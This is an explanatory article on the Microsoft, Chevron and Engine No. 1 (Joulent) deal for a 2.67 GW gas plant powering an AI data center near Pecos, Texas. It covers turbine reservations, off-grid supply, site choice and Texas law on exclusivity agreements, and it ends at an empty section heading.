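# The Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 power deal for a West Texas AI data center

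## The companies and why a data center would have its own gas plant

Project Kilby is a planned natural gas power plant near Pecos, in Reeves County, West Texas, that would supply a Microsoft data center. Microsoft, the oil producer Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced the plan. Around the start of April 2026, they disclosed an exclusivity agreement, a promise to negotiate only with each other for a time. On 22 June 2026, Chevron announced that one of its subsidiaries had signed a 20-year power purchase agreement with Microsoft, a contract for the output of a plant of about 2.67 gigawatts. The project still needs Chevron's final investment decision, the formal approval to spend the money, which the company expects to make by the end of 2026. *Chevron Raises Its Capital Spending to $19 Billion in 2027* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah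 on 3 December, included Kilby in Chevron's 2027 spending plans, with a start in 2028, but did not report a decision.

### The parties and what each brings

Microsoft needs the power for a data center campus at Pecos, which will add 2 gigawatts to its capacity. It is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud and AI data centers at very large scale. *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026), by Orrick, the law firm that advised Microsoft on the contract, describes the campus as one of the largest single additions in the company's history. The investment in the data center is several billion dollars over five to seven years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chevron signs power supply deal with Microsoft for Texas data centre* (2026).

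Microsoft's creditworthiness matters as much as its demand. A power plant takes decades to earn back its cost, and lenders will finance one only if they trust the buyer to keep paying. Latitude Media, an energy trade publication, expected Kilby to get financing without much trouble because Microsoft had already signed. By contrast, *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026) listed three very large Texas proposals that still lacked customers in August: Fermi's Project Matador, Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch and Energy Abundance's Data City.

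Chevron contributes gas, land and experience in building large projects. It is the second-largest producer in the Permian Basin, the oil region that covers much of West Texas, after ExxonMobil. Blum (2026) noted in *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal on powering West Texas AI data* that Chevron's output there exceeds a million barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that combines oil and gas by energy content) a day. Texas Pacific Land, a local landowner, provides further land and water services.

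Engine No. 1 became known in 2021 for a campaign that persuaded ExxonMobil shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's board against management's wishes. It now presents itself as a holding company for the reindustrialization of the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Engine No. 1 joined Chevron and the turbine maker GE Vernova in a plan to build gas plants of several gigawatts next to data centers. The timing was awkward because the Chinese startup DeepSeek had just released a chatbot that caused shares of American technology companies and some energy companies to fall.

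Engine No. 1's part in Kilby now belongs to Joulent, a power developer that Engine No. 1 built up over three years and introduced on the day of the Microsoft contract. Joulent calls Kilby its first power project. Joulent's main asset at the start was a set of gas turbines that Chris James, the founder of both firms, had ordered before the turbine shortage. In July 2026, National Grid Ventures, the commercial arm of the utility National Grid, agreed to pay $1.75 billion for 35% of Joulent, which values the company at about $5 billion.

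Sources differ on who owns Energy Forge One, the company that signed with Microsoft. Chevron and Joulent both describe it as a wholly owned Chevron subsidiary, but EnergyCapitalHTX, a Houston business site, called it a 50-50 joint venture between the two. Latitude Media reports that Chevron and Joulent are developing the plant through a 50-50 joint venture while a Chevron subsidiary holds the contract with Microsoft, which would explain both descriptions.

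### Power, energy and the number of homes

Power is the rate at which a machine makes or uses electricity, and energy is the amount it makes or uses over a period. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts for half an hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, so Kilby's 2.67 GW is 2.67 million kilowatts. That is its capacity, the most power it could deliver at one moment. If every machine ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, the plant would produce about 23,400 gigawatt-hours. It will produce less because the campus needs less power than the plant can deliver and machines need maintenance.

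Estimates of how many homes Kilby's output could power differ by a factor of four, though the arithmetic behind both is sound. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, equated 2.67 GW with the needs of about 2 million American homes. Another estimate is about 530,000 Texas homes.

The larger number is based on average use. An American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average over the year's 8,760 hours. At that rate, 2,670 megawatts (2.67 million kilowatts) would supply some 2.2 million homes. The smaller number is based on peak use, on a summer afternoon when everyone's air conditioner runs at once. A Texas rule of thumb for such hours is 200 homes per megawatt, or 5 kilowatts per home, so the same 2,670 megawatts would supply 534,000 homes.

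The average figure is the one to use for how much electricity the plant could make in a year. The peak figure is a better guide to how many households could rely on the plant alone, because it would have to meet their needs in the hour of highest demand. In practice, the power will go to Microsoft. Reeves County has about 4,000 households, by Blum's count, and at 1.2 kilowatts each they would need about 5 MW, less than 0.2% of Kilby's capacity.

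### On the grid and behind the meter

Most power plants sell into the public grid, which combines their output and delivers it to customers through meters. A grid operator continuously matches supply to demand. When one plant fails, others make up the loss, and customers seldom notice.

Behind-the-meter power goes directly to the customer from a plant on the customer's side of the meter, without entering that pool. Co-location, a term often used alongside it, means only that the plant and the data center are next to each other. A co-located plant may still sell all its power to the grid. A factory with a generator behind its meter usually keeps a grid connection for when the generator is down.

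According to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), the Kilby plant will start up with no connection to the local grid and will rely on batteries and many generating units to handle failures and sudden changes in the data center's demand. The companies intend to connect it later, a sequence that Joulent markets as "Across-the-Meter". Without a grid connection, the customer gives up the reserve that grid users share and has to pay for its own, which is probably one reason why the plant's capacity is a third larger than the campus's.

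In Latitude Media, Brian Boland, chief financial officer of Joulent when the contract was signed, compared the arrangement to Second World War-era refineries and steel mills, which had dedicated power plants. He said industrial companies "got a little bit spoiled" once the grid had spread.

### Why hyperscalers turned to on-site gas

The first reason is the long wait to connect to the grid. A company that wants a very large supply of power has to apply for interconnection, the physical and legal connection to the grid. The grid's engineers then study whether the existing lines and plants can handle the new load. If they can't, somebody has to build what is missing before the customer can switch on. According to Argus, more data center developers are building their own generation because of these waits.

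Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies division, also told investors in July that demand far exceeds supply, that the grid cannot keep up with the hyperscalers, and that he expects this to persist for years (Chevron, *2026 2Q Earnings Conference Call Edited Transcript*, 2026). His claim alone is weak evidence because he is selling an alternative to the grid, but public authorities have also acted as if the problem were real. Four days before the Kilby contract, federal regulators ordered grid operators to speed up power for AI data centers, as BNN Bloomberg reported, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott temporarily froze new data center connections in the state.

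The waiting times are long because the new customers are so large. A 2 GW campus uses as much power as about 1.7 million average homes, and Microsoft wants all of it at one site in a nearly empty county. Utilities are used to demand that grows by neighborhoods and shopping centers. Noelle Walsh, who heads Microsoft's cloud operations, gave the company's reason in Chevron's announcement, saying that growth in AI and cloud services requires energy infrastructure that can expand quickly and reliably.

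An on-site plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but its developer may have to wait for turbines instead. Argus put the wait for a new gas turbine at up to seven or eight years, so building on site is faster mainly for developers who ordered early, as Engine No. 1 had. Boland described the shortage of contractors who can engineer and build such plants as the industry's most acute supply problem.

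Household bills are the other main concern. When a large customer joins the grid, the added demand can raise wholesale prices, and utilities may recover the cost of new lines from everyone they serve. Argus reported that household electricity bills have risen by double digits in some American markets with many data centers. It did not say how much of the rise the data centers caused, but the political effect is clear. Gustavson described the Texas government's message to data center builders as an instruction to bring their own power and leave consumers unaffected.

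Boland argues that a plant like Kilby shields ordinary customers because Microsoft alone pays for the power it needs. The argument holds for the cost of wires and grid power as long as the campus stays off the grid. It is weaker for things that both on-site plants and public utilities have to buy, such as turbines and construction labor. Utilities must bid against projects like this one for them, and their customers will pay the higher price. None of the companies has estimated that effect, which could be small for a single plant and considerable for dozens.

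Boland says only gas, supported by batteries, has so far proved able to deliver steady power at this scale. Joulent hopes to add solar later. Latitude Media cited an assessment by the research firm Rhodium Group that off-grid data centers are a poor option for decarbonization because they rely so heavily on gas.

### Why Chevron entered the power business

Chevron had long generated electricity for some of its own oil and gas operations overseas, but selling power to others was new. Blum wrote in April that the two largest American oil companies had historically stayed out of the power sector and that the AI boom had changed Chevron's mind.

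According to Gustavson, Chevron had worked with Microsoft on cloud services for a decade and took part in early talks about powering AI, but it won no deals. He told Blum that the hyperscalers "were very focused on renewable power only", which was not one of Chevron's strengths. He said this began to change in about 2024, as power demand kept rising, concern about consumer prices grew, and the hyperscalers concluded that the grid would not carry the loads they wanted. They then came back to ask about natural gas. According to Blum, Microsoft relaxed its climate goals but did not abandon them.

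Mike Wirth, Chevron's chief executive, made a similar argument at the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston in March 2026. He called power "the great limiting element for growth" and said technology companies had realized they couldn't just run an extension cord from the grid to a data center. He said part of Chevron's work was explaining what they would have to commit to in a power purchase agreement to get electricity as fast as they said they wanted it. Wirth said wind and solar would have large roles, but gas was the foundation.

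Both men have an interest in saying that the market came to want Chevron's product. The dates partly support this account, since the partnership with Engine No. 1 followed in January 2025, soon after the change Gustavson describes. But Chevron was not the first to act, because James had ordered his turbines about two years before the partnership, when, by Gustavson's account, the hyperscalers were still asking for renewables.

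Gustavson said West Texas suited Chevron because it had a very large gas supply, a deregulated power market, and officials and landowners the company already knew, and because Texas was a state where "it's a little easier to get things done". The region itself also has little demand for power. Chevron could offer experience from remote sites abroad, where it had to generate its own electricity very reliably because there was no grid to fall back on.

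Chevron is aiming for a mid-teens percent annual return and for income that does not rise and fall with oil and gas prices, which is unusual for an oil company. How independent the income is of those prices depends on the contract's terms. Gustavson described the model to Blum as a platform for growth, and on the July call he spoke of advanced discussions about further projects.

Power is still a side business for Chevron. Eimear Bonner, its chief financial officer, said on the July call that the company's long-term spending range of $18 billion to $21 billion a year already allowed for a power project. Offshore Engineer's *Chevron to Step Up Overseas Oil and Gas Spending in 2027* (2026) puts the 2027 budget at up to $19.5 billion, which is within that range. That budget cuts spending on American oil and gas production by $2 billion, and Chevron expects its Permian output to level off. A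 power plant would let it earn more from a basin where it no longer plans to grow much.

Blum suggested that Wirth would raise gas production again for more projects like Kilby, and quoted Wirth's remark on the July call that the Permian could grow. The transcript gives little support for that reading. Wirth was answering an analyst's question about the Permian's prospects after 2030, and he discussed drilling technology and cash flow, not power plants.

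## Securing turbines and a site before there is a customer

Project Kilby began when Engine No. 1 reserved gas turbines, before it had a partner, a site or a customer for the power. Developers normally sign a customer first, then borrow against the contract and buy the turbines. That sequence fails when turbines take longer to get than anything else, because a hyperscaler that needs power in three years will not sign with a developer who can't get turbines for six.

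### How a turbine reservation works

GE Vernova, the American manufacturer of Kilby's largest machines, can build only a limited number of big turbines a year, and it sells places in its production schedule well in advance. Under a slot reservation agreement, the developer pays a deposit for a delivery period. It later converts the reservation into a firm order and pays further installments while the factory builds the machine.

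The deposits are large enough to affect the manufacturer's cash flow. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) raised its free cash flow forecast for the year by $500 million, to between $3.5 billion and $4 billion, mainly because of higher down payments on orders and reservations.

A developer may still have no buyer for its power when it has to convert its turbine reservation into a firm order. It can place the order anyway and pay for turbines that earn no revenue, or give up the slot, which normally means losing the deposit. It may also be able to transfer the slot to another developer, usually with the manufacturer's consent. Engine No. 1 has not published the terms of its agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much it stood to lose.

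In the market of 2025 and 2026, the loss would probably have been small. According to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in January 2026 that prices in the reservation agreements were 10 to 20 points higher than in the existing backlog. An older slot with an earlier delivery date would have found a buyer. The danger was a fall in demand for AI data centers. Every developer without a customer would then have tried to sell its slots at once, and their resale value would have collapsed just when Engine No. 1 needed it.

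That did not happen, and the bet paid off. Joulent's $5 billion valuation in July 2026 is only a rough guide to what an early place in the queue was worth once Microsoft had signed, because it also covered the contract itself and Joulent's plans for further projects, which Argus put at about 25 GW.

### From the first order to the choice of West Texas

Joulent's Brian Boland told Argus in June 2026 that Engine No. 1 had secured about 4 GW of turbines over the previous three years, before it partnered with Chevron. It had also bought transformers and circuit breakers. He called the early purchases "critical" to meeting Microsoft's 2028 date.

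The electrical equipment matters because a plant cannot deliver its power without transformers. Demand for this equipment has also grown quickly. GE Vernova's electrification business, which makes it, had a backlog of about $26 billion by December 2025, more than four times the level at the end of 2022.

Chevron, Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova announced their partnership on 28 January 2025. Chevron (2025) described a new company that would build "power foundries", large gas plants next to data centers, using seven GE Vernova 7HA turbines held under a slot reservation agreement. The plants were to deliver up to 4 GW, with the first in service by the end of 2027. The partners named three broad regions, the Southeast, the Midwest and the West, but no site or customer.

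Chevron's account dates the purchase later than Joulent's does. Gustavson told Blum in August 2026 that "we reserved equipment very early", a year and a half earlier. That would be about February 2025, whereas Boland's three years would put it in the middle of 2023. The two accounts are compatible if Gustavson was counting from when Chevron joined the project. The January 2025 announcement supports Boland's account for the large turbines, since the partners had already reserved them by then. Gustavson may also have meant other equipment, such as Kilby's smaller turbines, which the announcement did not mention.

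Neither account makes clear whether the reservation had become a firm order. A firm order is the best sign that a developer's equipment is secure. Boland described the supply chain as "secured", which could mean either a reservation or a firm order.

Chevron was spending on power well before it had a contract. Its capital expenditure rose from $16.4 billion in 2024 to $17.3 billion in 2025. Chevron (2026) attributed the increase largely to oil and gas assets acquired in its purchase of Hess and to investments in power for American data centers, but gave no separate figure for power. Power spending could have exceeded the $0.9 billion increase, because Chevron cut its spending on refining and marketing in the same year. Some of the money presumably went into equipment, since Chevron had not yet approved construction.

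On 12 November 2025, Chevron announced that it had chosen West Texas for its first project. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reported that the company was in exclusive talks with the data center's unnamed end user. The plant would have a capacity of up to 5 GW and start in 2027, a date that has since slipped. Microsoft's later contract covers 2.67 GW, a little more than half that capacity. The partners had planned to get only 4 GW from their seven turbines, so the 5 GW figure is best read as the most the site might one day hold.

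### The queue for turbines in 2026

GE Vernova reports its firm orders for gas turbines and its slot reservations as one total. That total was 62 GW at the end of September 2025 and 122 GW a year later, and GE Vernova (2026) expected it to reach at least 130 GW by the end of December.

Demand repeatedly exceeded the company's own forecasts. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported that Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, but in December he was expecting about 80 GW. In January 2026 he predicted about 100 GW during the year. The company reached that level by the end of the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Growth has since slowed, from 16 GW in the second quarter to 6 GW in the third.

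GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 GW a year by the middle of 2026 and was working on another 4 GW, half of it from its main American factory, in Greenville, South Carolina. Its queue of 122 GW is about six years of work at 20 GW a year, or about five at 24 GW. That fits with the company taking reservations in July for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The wait of seven to eight years that Argus reported is the upper end for the large manufacturers as a group.

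A developer who joined the queue in July 2026 would therefore get its turbines about three years after Kilby is due to deliver its first power. Engine No. 1's early order gave Kilby this advantage, but Joulent's next projects may not share it. The seven turbines announced in January 2025 were to provide up to 4 GW, about the amount Boland says Engine No. 1 secured, and Kilby will use at least seven. Unless Joulent has reserved more since, it will have to join the queue for the rest of its 25 GW. Chevron's standing with suppliers might help. Gustavson told Blum that since the Microsoft contract "everyone wants to talk to us", including turbine manufacturers.

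The backlog probably overstates how much of this equipment developers will buy. MarketBeat reported that 56 GW of the roughly 100 GW GE Vernova had under contract in April 2026 were reservations. Some of the holders have presumably reserved turbines before finding a customer, as Engine No. 1 did. If enough of them fail to find one, slots will come back on the market and the queue will shorten. There was little sign of that by October, when GE Vernova was still crediting favorable prices for better margins on its equipment backlog.

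Developers who hold turbine slots could also become less valuable to hyperscalers if hyperscalers buy turbines themselves, as they already do with electrical equipment. Utility Dive reported that data center orders at GE Vernova's electrification business totaled $900 million in roughly the first nine months of 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. A hyperscaler with its own turbines would still need someone to supply the gas and run the plant, which suits Chevron better than it suits a developer whose main asset is a place in the queue.

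### Large turbines, small turbines, engines and fuel cells

Kilby will use two sizes of turbine. Blum lists at least seven large GE Vernova machines and several Titan 350s, which are much smaller gas turbines made by Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. The large machines will provide most of the output, according to the Miami Herald's *Chevron and Microsoft bet big on data centers*.

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. In a simple-cycle plant, the turbine works alone and the heat in its exhaust is wasted. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine, which yields about 50% more power from the same fuel. Developers can also choose reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck engine, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it.

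The table's figures are rounded. The waits for the three smaller types are approximate, based on what sellers commonly quoted in 2025, and have probably lengthened since then as developers who could not get large turbines turned to smaller machines.

| Machine | Output of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Wait for a new order | Units needed for 2.67 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
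| GE Vernova 7HA, simple cycle | 290–430 MW | 42–43% | Delivery in 2031 (as of July 2026) | 7–10 |
| GE Vernova 7HA, combined cycle | 440–640 MW | 62–64% | Delivery in 2031, plus the steam equipment | 5–7 |
| Solar Titan 350 | 38 MW | About 40% | 1–3 years | About 70 |
| Reciprocating engine | 2–20 MW | 42–50% | 1–2 years | About 130–1,300 |
| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | 50–60% | Under a year | About 9,000 |

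A plant of Kilby's size needs only a few 7HAs, which is a great advantage because each turbine requires foundations, gas piping, controls and an electrical connection, and contractors who can do the work are scarce. But a single failure removes a large part of the supply. One 7HA would be about a seventh of Kilby's capacity and one Titan less than a sixtieth, which is a reason to have some of each.

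Engines and fuel cells waste less fuel than a simple-cycle turbine, and a developer can add them in small steps as a data center grows. But a 2.67 GW plant would need hundreds of engines, with many moving parts to maintain, or thousands of fuel cells, which have generally cost more per kilowatt than turbines. GE Vernova is itself developing a fuel cell, which Strazik said in December 2025 was 12 to 24 months from commercial sale.

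Developers who cannot wait for a large turbine can buy an older design. GE Vernova has built more than a thousand turbines of one such type, rated at about 90 MW, and has been increasing production of them at its factory in Belfort, France. Strazik called them very reliable but less efficient, and recommended them as "bridge power", a temporary supply until something better arrives. Kilby did not need them because Engine No. 1 had reserved large turbines early.

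The number of turbines also suggests how Kilby is designed. The January 2025 plan called for up to 4 GW from seven turbines, or about 570 MW each. No 7HA can produce that much alone, so the partners must have planned a combined-cycle plant. Kilby's 2.67 GW from at least seven turbines is at most 380 MW each, which is what a 7HA produces in simple cycle. Unless the owners mean to keep about a third of the plant in reserve, they have probably dropped the steam turbines, at least for now. A simple-cycle plant is cheaper and quicker to build, but it burns nearly 50% more gas per kilowatt-hour. That tradeoff makes more sense in West Texas than almost anywhere else in the country because gas there is so cheap.

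### Why Reeves County

The project site covers more than 2,000 acres near Pecos, according to the Miami Herald. That is about three square miles in a sparsely populated county of 2,600 square miles, so a developer can find enough open land without displacing anyone or building beside a suburb that might object to the noise. The site is also close to gas supplies, and Chevron will build a pipeline of roughly 20 miles to the Waha Hub, where the region's gas pipelines meet.

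Gustavson's other argument for the area was its deregulated power market. In many American states, a single utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity in its territory, so a company that wants to build a plant for one customer there has to work through that utility or get an exemption. Most of Texas separates running the wires from generating and selling power, and companies compete to generate and sell it. This makes it easier for a newcomer like Chevron to contract directly with Microsoft, and later to sell surplus power at market prices if the plant joins the grid.

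Texas Pacific Land is adding land and water services to what Chevron supplies. It is one of the largest private landowners in Texas, with holdings that go back to a nineteenth-century railroad. An oil company may need such a partner even where it has thousands of wells, because Texas law allows different parties to own the surface and the minerals beneath it, and the right to drill does not include the right to build a power plant on the surface. Blum does not give a price, an acreage or a volume of water for the arrangement, so it is unclear how much the project depends on it.

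The site's remoteness makes land available but complicates its network connections. Cloud companies have usually built near large cities, where fiber-optic cables converge and users are close. Pecos is about 400 miles from Dallas, the nearest major hub for internet traffic. Light in a fiber covers about 125 miles in a millisecond, so a signal needs six or seven milliseconds for the round trip, and somewhat more on real cable routes. That delay would matter for some financial trading, but it hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer, and even less for training a model, which involves no users. Providing enough capacity is harder, because a campus of this size needs several high-capacity cables on separate routes so that a single cut cannot disconnect it.

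Labor is likely to be a bigger problem. Chevron expects the project to support nearly 2,000 jobs, the Miami Herald reported, which is one for every two households in the county. Most of the workers will have to come from elsewhere and will need housing, and the oil industry already competes for workers and housing in the area.

West Texas remains Chevron's first choice, but the company has other places in mind for later projects. Gustavson named the Rockies, Ohio, Illinois, Indiana and the Eagle Ford Shale in South Texas. He told Blum that Chevron would be "customer-led" in choosing among them.

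The site is in one respect a riskier commitment than the turbines, because the owner can send a turbine to another project until it is installed. The January 2025 plan, which covered three regions, assumed this flexibility. Once the plant is built in Reeves County, Microsoft will be its only customer, and no one nearby could use more than a small fraction of its output. Without a connection to the Texas grid, the owners would have no other buyer.

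## What the exclusivity agreement did and did not commit the companies to

Microsoft's involvement became public on 31 March 2026, more than a year after Chevron and Engine No. 1 announced their turbine reservation. In a joint statement, the three companies said they had signed an exclusivity agreement for a "proposed power generation and electricity offtake arrangement", where offtake means buying a plant's output. They also said they had not finalized any commercial terms and that there was "no definitive agreement at this time". Reuters carried the statement that evening (Babu, 2026, *Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 sign exclusive deal for power supply*), and Fortune followed on 1 April (Blum, 2026, *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal*).

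### Where the figures came from

The best-known figures, a cost of about $7 billion and an initial output of 2,500 MW, came from a Bloomberg report, not the joint statement. In *Microsoft in Talks With Chevron, Engine No. 1*, Carnevali and Crowley (2026) attributed them to people familiar with the talks, who asked for anonymity because the talks were ongoing.

The output figure has better support than the cost. Chevron had already said that the plant would take three years to build up to 2,500 MW, according to the same report, and it had mentioned a possible 5,000 MW in November 2025. The Miami Herald noted in June, after the contract, that Chevron had still not disclosed a cost estimate and that the $7 billion figure still came from unnamed people.

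The size of the data center was also uncertain. EnergyCapital HTX's *Chevron eyes $7B Texas power plant for Microsoft data center campus* described a 2.5 GW campus on 7,000 acres near Pecos. The campus in the June contract is 2 GW. Either Microsoft reduced its plans or the early reports mistook the plant's output for the campus's demand.

### How exclusivity works

The three companies have not published their agreement. Outsiders do not know how long it ran, which state's law governed it, whether anyone paid for it, or whether it restricted Microsoft as well as Chevron. They can only infer its likely contents from similar agreements, some of which have become public through lawsuits.

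A power contract takes months of work by engineers, lawyers and bankers, and neither side wants to pay for that work while the other is about to sign with someone else. Companies usually address this with a "no-shop" clause. *John Wood Group USA, Inc. v. Ico, Inc* (Schneider, 2000), a Texas appeals court decision, quotes one from a 1994 letter about the sale of a maker of pipe inspection equipment. For two months, the sellers and their officers, employees and agents could not discuss a sale with anyone else or solicit offers unless they paid the buyer $500,000.

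Two months is a normal length for an exclusivity period. JD Supra's *Texas Letter of Intent Guide* gives 30 to 90 days as common in business acquisitions. Power deals can take longer because the two sides have to design a plant together, but Chevron and Microsoft had a contract 83 days after their announcement. The exclusive period may have been longer, since Chevron had said in November that it was in exclusive talks with an unnamed customer.

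The two sides also have to exchange information they would normally keep from competitors. The data center's engineers have to reveal how fast the campus will grow and how sharply its demand can jump within seconds, and the power developer has to reveal when its turbines will arrive and what the plant will cost. A hyperscaler could use the developer's information to bargain with another developer. A confidentiality clause therefore usually outlasts the exclusivity. In the 1994 letter, the clause ran for a year after the date of the agreement if the sale fell through.

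Each side commonly pays its own lawyers, but joint engineering work may need a separate agreement on costs. Reed Smith's *Texas Supreme Court reaffirms the principle of freedom of contract* (2020) describes how two pipeline companies, Energy Transfer and Enterprise, explored turning a gas pipeline into an oil pipeline in 2011. They signed a confidentiality agreement and a letter listing non-binding terms, and had an agreement on reimbursing costs.

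If the exclusivity period ends without a contract, the seller can negotiate with others again. This happened at Project Matador, a very large project Fermi America has proposed in Texas. According to Fermi America's *Update on AICA* (2025), the company signed a letter of intent with a creditworthy tenant on 19 September 2025, and the tenant later agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction. The exclusivity period expired on 9 December, after 81 days, with no lease. Fermi began talks with several other potential tenants, and on 11 December the first tenant canceled the advance, which Fermi had not drawn on. The two kept negotiating, but without result. The following May, Fermi's chair, Marius Haas, still listed a binding tenant agreement among the company's goals for the next 90 days, according to Morningstar's *Fermi reports "uptick" in interest at Project Matador energy campus*.

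### Which promises a court would enforce

The 1994 letter stated that eight of its clauses were binding, including those on the no-shop commitment, confidentiality, fees, access to the books and the termination date. The other six covered the deal itself, including the assets, price and closing conditions. This division is usual, and the Texas Real Estate Research Center advises putting binding promises in a separate section to avoid confusion with the rest.

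The sale in the 1994 letter fell through, and after the no-shop period ended, the sellers sold to a rival bidder for about $4 million. The would-be buyer, ICO, sued, and a jury awarded it $8.5 million for breach of contract. The appeals court reversed the award, holding that Texas law does not enforce a promise to negotiate, even in good faith, and that breaking a no-shop or confidentiality clause does not entitle the other side to the profits it expected from the deal. ICO could still try to prove that the sellers had broken the no-shop clause, but it could recover at most the $500,000 for that.

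Other states are less lenient. In Illinois, as Schneider noted, a company can recover its lost profits if it proves that the parties would have signed a final contract had the other side not acted in bad faith. The risk to Chevron or Microsoft of negotiating in bad faith therefore depended partly on which state's law they had chosen, which did not have to be Texas law just because the plant would be in Texas.

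The phrase "definitive agreement" in the joint statement also has a legal purpose. In *Chalker Energy Partners III, LLC, et al. v. Le Norman Operating LLC* (2020), the Texas Supreme Court considered a sale of oil and gas interests in which a bidder had accepted a clause saying that no contract would exist until the parties had executed and delivered a definitive agreement. The bidder later offered $230 million by email, and the sellers replied that they were on board, subject to a formal contract. Eight days later, the sellers signed with a rival. The court held that the emails did not meet the clause's requirement, even though they named the price, the share for sale and a closing date.

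Companies want such wording because a court may otherwise find a contract where one side thought it was still negotiating. In the 1980s lawsuit over Getty Oil, which Hecht called "a $10.53 billion handshake", a Texas jury found that Getty's owners had already committed themselves to Pennzoil. Vague qualifications offer less protection. In a case about six amusement park rides, the Texas Supreme Court found that the words "subject to legal documentation" did not settle whether the parties had a binding contract, and left the question to a jury. A company that starts to carry out a draft contract also makes it harder to argue that the draft was not binding.

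Companies that plan a project together can become legal partners without intending to. Enterprise left the pipeline venture and went ahead with another company, and a trial court awarded Energy Transfer more than $500 million on the theory that the two had formed a partnership. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that theory in January 2020 because, as Reed Smith explains, companies can agree in advance on conditions that must be met before a partnership exists.

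Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1 had good reason to say publicly that they had no definitive agreement. If their exclusivity agreement followed the usual pattern, Microsoft did not have to buy any power and Chevron did not have to build anything. Chevron probably could not offer the same power to anyone else for a time.

### The steps from a first letter to a working plant

Energy projects go through a series of documents and decisions, each usually committing more money than the last. The table lists these steps in their normal order, with the wording that identifies each one in an announcement.

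| Step | Typical wording | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding or letter of intent | "non-binding", "exploring", "intends to" | The companies are interested | Either side can usually leave at little cost |
| Exclusivity agreement | "exclusive talks", "no definitive agreement" | At least one side has stopped talking to rivals for a time | The talks fail or the period runs out |
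| Power purchase agreement | "signed", with a capacity and a number of years | Buyer and seller have agreed on terms | The project fails to get permits, financing or the owner's approval |
| Final investment decision | "approved", "sanctioned", "reached FID" | The owner has committed the money | Costs rise or construction runs late |
| Notice to proceed | "full notice to proceed" | The contractor has the order to build | Equipment or workers arrive late |
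| First power | "first power", "energized" | At least one machine is delivering electricity | The remaining machines are late or unreliable |

These steps do not always happen in the same order. A letter of intent may contain an exclusivity clause, as Fermi's did, and an owner may give a contractor limited notice to start on the foundations before it approves the whole project. Engine No. 1 reserved turbines before any of these steps. Words such as "expected", "proposed" and "targeting" usually mean that a step has not happened yet.

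In its first-quarter results of 1 May, Chevron (2026) listed the exclusivity agreement as a business milestone, along with a final investment decision on Aseng, a gas project in Equatorial Guinea. The Aseng decision committed Chevron to building the project, but in West Texas it still had only a "proposed" agreement to sell power, a month after the joint statement.

### What each side gained and gave up

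The agreement mainly gave Microsoft time to negotiate with a developer that had turbines. As long as Chevron could not negotiate with others, competing hyperscalers could not get the plant. This protection was important to Microsoft because it planned to double its data center footprint within two years.

Microsoft had also just seen how quickly a site can go to a different tenant. Crusoe, a data center developer, was building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and had been negotiating with them to expand it. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on 7 March that the talks had collapsed after dragging on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, and that Meta was considering the site. By 24 March, Microsoft had agreed to rent the site, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters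 that the company had nothing to share.

OpenAI gave a simpler explanation for dropping the expansion. Its head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had considered it but chose to put the capacity elsewhere, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a company whose needs have changed may well prefer other locations.

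Crusoe (2026) confirmed Microsoft's role on 27 March, four days before the Chevron announcement. It described a two-building, 900 MW campus with its own 900 MW power plant. Bloomberg had put the site at roughly 700 MW. Both figures are probably right, because the buildings will hold 672 MW of computing equipment (336 MW each), and cooling and other systems also need power. Crusoe was already clearing land and expected to energize the first building in mid-2027.

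The new Abilene campus is less than half the size of the one at Pecos, so it could not fully replace it, and Microsoft apparently wanted both. Still, with 900 MW on the way at Abilene, Microsoft could leave the talks with Chevron if the price was too high. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that Microsoft had promised to stop looking for power at other sites, so the company seems to have given up little.

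Chevron gave up more, because it had to turn away other potential customers for this plant. Blum reported that it had negotiated with potential hyperscaler customers for months, which is hard to reconcile with Chevron's November statement that it was already in exclusive talks with one customer. Chevron has not explained the discrepancy. That customer may have been Microsoft, with the March agreement renewing or formalizing the arrangement, or an earlier candidate may have dropped out. The negotiations with others may also have concerned later plants.

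If Microsoft had walked away, Chevron would have had to go back to companies it had turned down, with less time before its turbines arrived. That risk was limited because turbines were scarce and another hyperscaler would probably have wanted them. In return, Chevron could design the plant around one customer's needs and prepare its financing around a strong prospective buyer. Carnevali and Crowley noted that a deal with Microsoft would help pay for construction, but the exclusivity agreement alone could not.

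Like Chevron, Engine No. 1 held an option to take half of the project and contribute half of the capital, according to the Miami Herald. The option would be worth much more with Microsoft as a customer than without one.

### The headlines

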